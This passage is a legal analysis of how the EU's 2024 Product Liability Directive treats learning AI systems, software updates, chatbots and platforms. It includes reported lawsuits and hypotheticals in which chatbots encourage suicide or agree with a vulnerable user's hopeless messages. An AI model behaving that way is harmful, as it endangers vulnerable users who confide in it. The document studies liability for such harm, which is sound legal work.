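One weakness of tying liability to the ability to send updates is that a manufacturer might try to end its exposure by switching off its servers. A court could reply that a connected product that loses its safety updates midway through its expected lifespan was never safe enough to sell. Recital 30 supports this by listing expected lifespan among the characteristics that determine what the public may expect.

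The victim's rights normally expire ten years after a product's release, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, however long the manufacturer keeps control of the product. A substantial modification restarts the period, but ordinary updates do not. According to Recital 40, an AI system's learning can amount to a substantial modification. But where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A manufacturer that foresaw a great deal of learning will therefore find it easier to argue that the original ten years still apply.

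The new rules on later defects may also displace older national ones. In Germany, a manufacturer that fails to monitor its product after sale can be liable for fault under the Civil Code. Beate Gsell and Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer, in a chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, accept that the 1985 Directive could be read as leaving the time after release to national law. They consider that reading hardly tenable now that the new Directive regulates defects that arise or become discoverable later. National claims survive only if they rest on grounds other than the product's defectiveness. Gsell and Mayrhofer are unsure whether the German claim meets this condition, because German courts have brought fault so close to defectiveness.

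The "missed updates" in the chapter's title are law reforms, not software updates. Lawmakers missed the chance to say clearly which national claims survive and to create a European liability for services alongside the one for products. The uncertainty about national claims could leave some victims without compensation, because the German claim, which may not survive, can last for up to 30 years.

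### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The Directive also kept the development-risk defence but changed the relevant time. To use it, the manufacturer must prove under Article 11(1)(e) that the objective state of knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Izquierdo Grau describes the defence as the legislative reaction to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in unborn children, and wonders whether it should still apply now that AI and goods with digital elements are gaining market share.

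The ELI team objected to this "or" in 2023, but it remains in the Directive. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the defence applies whenever the defect was undiscoverable at release. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests instead that the defence fails if the defect becomes discoverable while the manufacturer can still update the product. This is the better reading, because a manufacturer free to choose would nearly always choose the day of release, when people knew least.

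The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, regardless of how long it takes to repair. This can be harsh, because if researchers publish their discovery of a defect one day and the accident happens the next, the manufacturer loses the defence even though none could have written and tested an update in time.

Gsell and Mayrhofer relate the defence to the defect and not merely to the risk, so it fails only if the manufacturer could have recognised that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A car maker that knew its learning car might learn something odd can therefore still claim that nobody could have known the risk was greater than the public has to accept. That claim becomes harder to sustain with every year of data the maker collects from its cars.

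Article 18 lets member states keep existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may introduce new ones only for specific categories of products, and only if the exclusion is proportionate and serves the public interest. They must then wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion from the Commission. A state could probably exclude the defence for self-driving cars in this way, but it can no longer introduce an exclusion for all products, as the 1985 Directive allowed.

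According to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*, Germany is keeping the defence, but a manufacturer that retains control, for example over a learning AI system, may not be able to use it. German courts already refuse the defence for manufacturing defects, where the design is sound but a single item is faulty. The Federal Court of Justice established this in a 1995 case about a mineral-water bottle, but the Austrian Supreme Court took a different view that year. Gsell and Mayrhofer conclude that Germany must either notify the Commission of this rule as an existing exclusion or have the Court of Justice confirm it as an interpretation of the defence.

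The disagreement between the two courts matters little for ordinary software, because a programming error is normally in every copy. A car is harder to classify if it has learned something that no other car of its model has. It resembles the one bad bottle, but the cause lies in a design that all the cars share.

### How to tell that software is defective

All these rules on timing presuppose a defect, and the Directive largely leaves judges to decide what counts as one. It does not divide defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects, as American law does. The Court of Justice can interpret the general definition, but national courts will decide whether, for instance, an app that assesses skin lesions has to be free from any risk of error.

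According to the ELI paper, a court can decide whether software is defective by asking whether its behaviour creates a risk that people can reasonably expect not to exist. The court does not have to inspect the code or compare it with a hypothetical correct version. This particularly helps victims of machine learning, because there may be no faulty line of code to find. Citing Koch's 2019 chapter, the paper cautions that errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable, whereas a defect in a traditional product is an exception. Harm alone therefore does not prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to absolute safety.

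This leaves open how many errors are too many. Koch and his co-authors expect the threshold to be particularly difficult to set while technology progresses so quickly, and refer to the doubts that Borghetti, one of the co-authors, raised in his 2019 chapter *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?*. Part of the difficulty is finding something to compare the system with. A human driver is a poor comparison for a system that has fewer accidents overall but makes mistakes no human would make. If systems are compared with the best one on the market, every other system is defective, which is hard to reconcile with Article 7(3).

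Courts may also find it hard to ignore alternative designs. Gsell and Mayrhofer note that the German Federal Court of Justice, when deciding whether a product was defective in a case about airbags, considered which safety measures had been necessary. A court that does this with a driving system will soon need experts to explain what the developers could have done differently, and the code may become relevant again.

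The paper leaves open whether a court may weigh risks against benefits, and predicts that the dispute will continue until the Court of Justice resolves it. Andreas Spickhoff, in the volume edited by Ebers and colleagues, sees room for economic analysis in the concept of defect. The outcome depends heavily on what the court weighs. If it weighs all the lives a driving system saves against the injury it caused, an injured pedestrian may lose her claim because the car protected other people. If it compares only the cost of a particular improvement with the accidents that improvement would have prevented, the system's general benefits do not count against her. The second comparison is much fairer to her, but it requires the inquiry into alternative designs that the ELI paper's approach was meant to avoid.

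### One car under three laws

Suppose a car maker releases a self-driving car in March 2027. The car keeps learning from its journeys, and the car maker can update it at any time. The last update is in March 2029. In September 2029 the car injures a pedestrian, who can prove how the accident happened. The table shows whether the car maker would be liable to her if each law applied to these facts.

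| Cause of the accident | 1985 Directive | ELI Draft of 2022 | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car maker's update was faulty | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The car learned a dangerous behaviour | Unsettled | Yes, if the court follows the drafters' comment | Yes, if the court finds a defect |
| The danger became known after the last update, and no fix followed | No | Not for the defect itself | Probably yes |
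| The owner installed another company's update without the car maker's consent | No | No | Probably not |

If the March update made the car worse at recognising people, the car maker can still rely under the 1985 Directive on the car having been safe in 2027. The pedestrian would need a court to accept Wagner's argument that updated features should be judged as of the date of the update. She does not need that argument under the two later texts, because the defect came from the car maker's own update.

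Perhaps the update was harmless, but the car learned from passing the same bus stop every day that people waiting there never step into the road. Under the 1985 Directive, both sides can plausibly argue about whether the defect existed at release. The ELI Draft's comment would decide the case for the pedestrian, but a court that rejected the comment could find that the defect arose after the last update and excuse the car maker. The 2024 Directive rules out that defence because the learning software remained within the car maker's control. The pedestrian still has to persuade the court that the car's misjudgement was a defect and not one of the errors that even a good system makes.

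In the third case, researchers discover in June 2029 that the cameras overlook people carrying large umbrellas. The flaw had been there since 2027, so the later-defect defence is irrelevant and the outcome depends on the development-risk defence. Under the 1985 Directive, that defence depends on what could be known in March 2027, and under the ELI Draft, on what could be known in March 2029. Nobody could have found the flaw on either date, so the car maker keeps the defence under both. Under the Draft, the pedestrian might have a separate claim if safety law required the car maker to act. Under the 2024 Directive, the car maker loses the defence in June 2029 if courts follow Recital 52. If the danger had instead been a new hacking technique, against which the car was adequately protected in 2027, the pedestrian would rely on the exception for missing safety updates.

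The unauthorised update is the hardest case under the new law. For example, an owner might install software from a tuning company that makes the car brake later. The car maker has not consented, but it can still send updates, and on a literal reading of Article 4(5) that ability is enough for control. Recital 50 is narrower and covers software that the manufacturer supplies or whose supply it authorises. Courts should prefer the narrower reading because it fits Wagner's summary of the principle, "No control, no liability".

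The pedestrian could still argue that the car should have rejected the tuning company's software. If the car's protection against tampering was inadequate at release, the car maker is liable, and Article 13 does not allow a court to reduce that liability because a third party contributed to the accident. She can also sue the tuning company. According to Recital 36, the manufacturer of a component added outside the car maker's control is liable if the component is itself a product, and software is a product under the 2024 Directive.

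## Chatbots, online services and the start of the new rules, 2026

The 2024 Directive applies to new products from 9 December 2026. Member states must adopt it into national law by then, and Austria, where Koch teaches, will almost certainly miss the deadline.

By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the international law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) on 4 December that the German parliament passed its act on 8 October and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 27 October. The Austrian Ministry of Justice did not send its draft to parliament until 23 October. The consultation closed on 12 November,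 and parliament's website still showed no government bill.

The delay could hurt Austrian victims. A directive binds states, so nobody can rely on it directly against a private company. Until the new act is in force, Austrian courts have to apply the Product Liability Act of 1988 and read it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. That Act defines a product as a tangible movable, which a chatbot plainly is not. The draft has the same cut-off date as the Directive, so a late act might still apply retroactively to products sold in the meantime. If it does not, a victim might have to seek compensation from the Austrian state for its delay.

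The cut-off is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a lawnmower. A chatbot that went online in 2024 comes under the new law only after a substantial modification, but replacing the underlying model may well count as one.

The national laws will differ. Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence, Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany makes an exception for genetically engineered products.

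### Where a product ends and a service begins

American lawsuits prompted the European Law Institute (ELI) paper of June 2026. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users, and considered this a substantial factor in the claimant's harm. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. *K.G.M.* is a test case for more than 1,900 lawsuits that the Californian courts have combined. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT coached him into it. The ELI noted that few such cases had reached a final decision by June 2026, partly because companies had settled many of them.

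Koch and his co-authors expect similar claims in Europe, where a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot or a social network is a product. Article 4(1) of the 2024 Directive lists software as a product, and under Recital 13 it does not matter how a company supplies it. This includes software that runs on the provider's servers and reaches customers over the internet, as the ELI team had asked in 2023. But Recital 17 excludes services as such, and no EU law defines the boundary between software and services. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, but this does not distinguish it from online services, which also consist of code.

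The ELI Draft of 2022 would largely have avoided this problem by treating digital services as products. Under the Directive, the distinction between products and services matters for software that people use on its own, but not for software inside another product, since a component can also be a related service.

Until the Court of Justice decides, the authors tentatively propose asking who uses the software. A company that releases software for others to use supplies a product, like a car dealer. A company that uses software itself to do something for a customer provides a service, like a taxi firm. A lawyer who drafts part of a brief with generative AI is still providing a service to her client.

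The authors suggest four criteria for identifying the user: who chose the software over other means, who decides when and how often to run it, who enters the prompts or other data, and who primarily checks the output. Someone driving her own car chooses the car, decides when to leave, steers, and is the first to notice whether she has arrived. A taxi passenger leaves all of this to the driver and the firm. A bank that can enter its customers' data into a credit-scoring system at any hour is using that system. If the bank has to send the data to another company and wait for that company's office hours, the other company is more likely to be the user.

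The criteria work well for the paper's example of a companion chatbot that strongly suggests suicide as a solution when a lonely person asks it for advice. The user chose the chatbot, decides when to talk to it, types the messages and reads the replies herself. The chatbot is therefore a product, and its provider may be liable as the manufacturer.

In another example, a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer. The system classifies a patient's tissue as healthy, and she dies after delayed treatment. The hospital is the user, and its interpretation of the output is a service outside the Directive. But the developer supplied the hospital with a product and can therefore be liable under the Directive, even though the patient never used the software. If she had uploaded a photograph to a melanoma app, she would have been the user, and the app would also be a product.

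The content-moderation example is less convincing. A social media company's own system fills a user's feed with negative posts, and the user becomes depressed and attempts suicide. The authors think the moderation may be a service because it is an integral part of the platform, but their criteria do not clearly support that conclusion. The user decides whether and when to open the app, and nobody else checks his feed before he sees it, but the platform chose the algorithm and supplies most of the data. The authors do not rank the criteria, so a court could use them to reach either result.

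The first criterion is a little shaky even for chatbots, because a provider can replace the model overnight, and the customer is then no longer using exactly the software she chose. The fourth criterion is difficult to apply to children and people in a crisis, who may be unable to judge what a chatbot tells them. It would be perverse to treat a chatbot as less of a product because its users are vulnerable, so the criterion should depend on whom the provider leaves to check the output, even if that person cannot check it well.

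The authors justify their test by pointing to the gap between release and use, which typically lets a manufacturer make sure beforehand that the product has no defects. They acknowledge that this gap may be hard to find in software that keeps changing on the provider's servers. But a provider that runs its chatbot every day keeps the kind of control for which the Directive extends liability after sale, so a small gap is a poor reason to exempt the provider.

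### Information, and the *Krone* judgment

Recital 13 also excludes mere information, following the *Krone* judgment on wrong advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute applies the judgment to social media in three variations on one example. A user looking for a skin remedy finds a recipe for a horseradish poultice. Because of a typing error in the recipe, he leaves the poultice on for eight hours instead of eight minutes and injures his skin.

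If the platform only displayed somebody else's post, it is in the same position as the newspaper. If its AI system generated the recipe from various sources, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. In the last variation, many users had posted the correct time, but the system had wrongly learned to show only the longest treatment. The authors would hold the platform liable here too, because the system's selection caused the injury.

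This last distinction is difficult to apply, since a platform that ranks posts always favors some over others. American courts disagree on a similar point. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for other people's content. In 2024, one federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that this protection did not cover TikTok's recommendations, which it regarded as the company's own speech. In 2025, another refused in *M.P. v. Meta* to treat the algorithm separately from the content it distributed. The distinction is also meant to avoid conflicts with the EU's Digital Services Act, which exempts companies from liability for content they merely host.

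### Three routes to a claim

The simplest approach is to treat the online offering itself as software. This should be enough for a companion chatbot, unless the Court of Justice draws the line between products and services differently.

If the offering is a service, the victim can instead sue the developer of any defective software behind it, which is sometimes the service provider itself. This argument relies on *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish case about a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney before a transplant. One hospital had made the fluid for another hospital run by the same authority, and nobody had sold it. The Court of Justice nevertheless held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation. Article 4 of the 2024 Directive now covers manufacturers that make products for their own use, so a social network that built its own moderation system could be liable as its manufacturer.

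A provider is liable as a producer only if it made the software or had it made. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a hospital was not liable as a producer for a defective heated mattress from another manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic AI therefore faces strict liability, while one that buys the same system does not. This distinction is defensible because only the first hospital could have designed the system differently, but it may discourage hospitals from building their own.

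An algorithm is much harder to separate from a service than a fluid is from an operation, which weakens this route. A laboratory can test the fluid without a surgeon, but a moderation algorithm does little except decide what the platform shows, so the Court may find that assessing it separately amounts to applying product liability to the service. One heading in the volume edited by Ebers and colleagues already describes something similar as service liability "through the back door".

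The remaining argument is that a dangerous feed could make the app defective. An app is clearly software, and the service behind it may count as a related service, and thus as a component. A social media feed easily fits the definition of a related service, since the app is of little use without it. But the same is true of almost every online service with an app, so the argument would leave little of the exclusion in Recital 17. It would also be odd if a user who opened the same feed in a browser had no claim. The authors themselves wonder whether the argument is "too far-fetched" and whether the app is really what caused the harm.

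### A self-harm claim in court

Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot in Germany in February 2027. A student uses it for months and becomes depressed. Its messages encourage her to end her life, and she attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries. A court accepts that the chatbot is a product.

Her physical injuries are covered, and so is her depression if it is "medically recognised damage to psychological health" under Article 6(1)(a). Under Recital 21, a medical professional has to certify the condition, and it must affect her general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Anxiety or unhappiness below that threshold is not covered, even where national law would otherwise compensate it. German law determines whether she receives anything for pain and suffering, and how much.

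She then has to prove a defect. The authors leave it to national courts to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot will not encourage suicide. It is hard to imagine a court saying no, particularly if the company aimed the chatbot at minors, because Article 7(2)(h) requires courts to consider the needs of the intended users. A chatbot that never mentions suicide but agrees with every hopeless thing she writes is a much harder case.

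Like the Commission's proposal, Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose evidence. According to a Mondaq commentary on the German bill, this may include test records, product-monitoring data and even documents the company must first compile from information it holds. The court must protect trade secrets and may restrict who sees the material. She can apply for such an order only once a lawsuit is pending.

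Under Article 10(2), courts presume a defect if the company disobeys the disclosure order, if the chatbot breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if there is an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. The last situation is in Article 10(2)(c), which the ELI paper misnumbers as Article 10(1)(c). Identifying an obvious malfunction requires some idea of what the product should never do. The agreeable chatbot has no obvious malfunction, but a chatbot that explicitly encourages suicide probably does, so the student's own chat history could be her best evidence.

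If she faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, she can rely on the presumption in Article 10(4), as long as she can show that a defect is likely. A&O Shearman notes that the German bill envisages this presumption particularly for disputes about how an AI system functions. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording, and Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

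Article 10(4) comes closest to the reversal of the burden of proof that Koch opposed in 2019. The reversal is only partial, because a claimant must still show that a defect is likely. Once she has, the company bears the risk of any remaining doubt, which will often be considerable in disputes about AI.

Causation may be her greatest difficulty, because she harmed herself by acting on what the chatbot wrote, and other things, such as bullying at her university, may have contributed. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. This should help her, because self-harm is the harm one would expect from a chatbot that encourages it, but the company will point to the bullying and to any earlier illness. Article 10(4) can help with causation too, again if she shows that the link is likely.

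The Directive does not define causation. National courts apply their own tests, such as whether the harm was foreseeable or sufficiently direct, as long as those tests do not make the Directive ineffective. The ELI paper refers to a 2020 study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller, who proposed treating people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of how the software operates. On that view, the student's decision does not break the causal link if the company could foresee that some users would follow the chatbot's advice. That view is surely right for a companion chatbot, because the company sells it to lonely people as something to confide in.

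Countries also differ on what happens when several causes may have contributed to the harm. Koch edited a comparative volume on proportional liability with Israel Gilead and Michael Green in 2013. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, describes an Austrian case in which a 12-year-old found a piece of metal in his mouth while eating canned chicken. He was not physically hurt but developed an obsessive-compulsive disorder, to which the incident contributed only 10 to 15 per cent. The Austrian Supreme Court still held the defendant liable because such a reaction was reasonably foreseeable. A court that reasoned this way would be unlikely to reject the student's claim merely because the chatbot was one cause among several.

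### What remains for national law

These questions do not arise for much of the harm that AI causes, because Article 6 does not cover it. Examples include discrimination, manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, which often cause no injury or property damage. The Directive also excludes purely financial loss, so someone who loses her savings through flawed investment software has no claim under it.

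The revised directive protects data only in part. A user can claim if defective software deletes her private photographs, but not if it lets a stranger copy them. A freelancer who uses one laptop for work and private purposes can claim for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of files that she also used for work.

The boundary between injury and financial loss is uncertain. In November 2025 the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a woman's lost earnings were damage caused by personal injury, after her contraceptive coil broke and led to an unintended pregnancy. Chambers reports that the Supreme Court has suspended a similar case until the Court of Justice answers. The question concerns the 1985 Directive, but the 2024 Directive likewise allows compensation for financial loss only if it results from one of the listed kinds of harm.

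Victims whose harm falls outside Article 6 have to rely on contract or national fault-based liability. They may be able to base a claim on a breach of the AI Act or the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, and its Article 54 provides for compensation. The ELI's rejected chapter on breaches of safety law would have given some of these victims a uniform claim.

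The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have left liability claims to national law but harmonised the rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for people harmed by AI. The Commission formally withdrew it in 2025. The rejected bank customer in the ELI team's 2023 example therefore has neither a harmonised liability claim nor special EU rules on AI to help her prove fault. Equality law may help her, but only if the system disadvantaged her on a protected ground, such as sex or ethnic origin.
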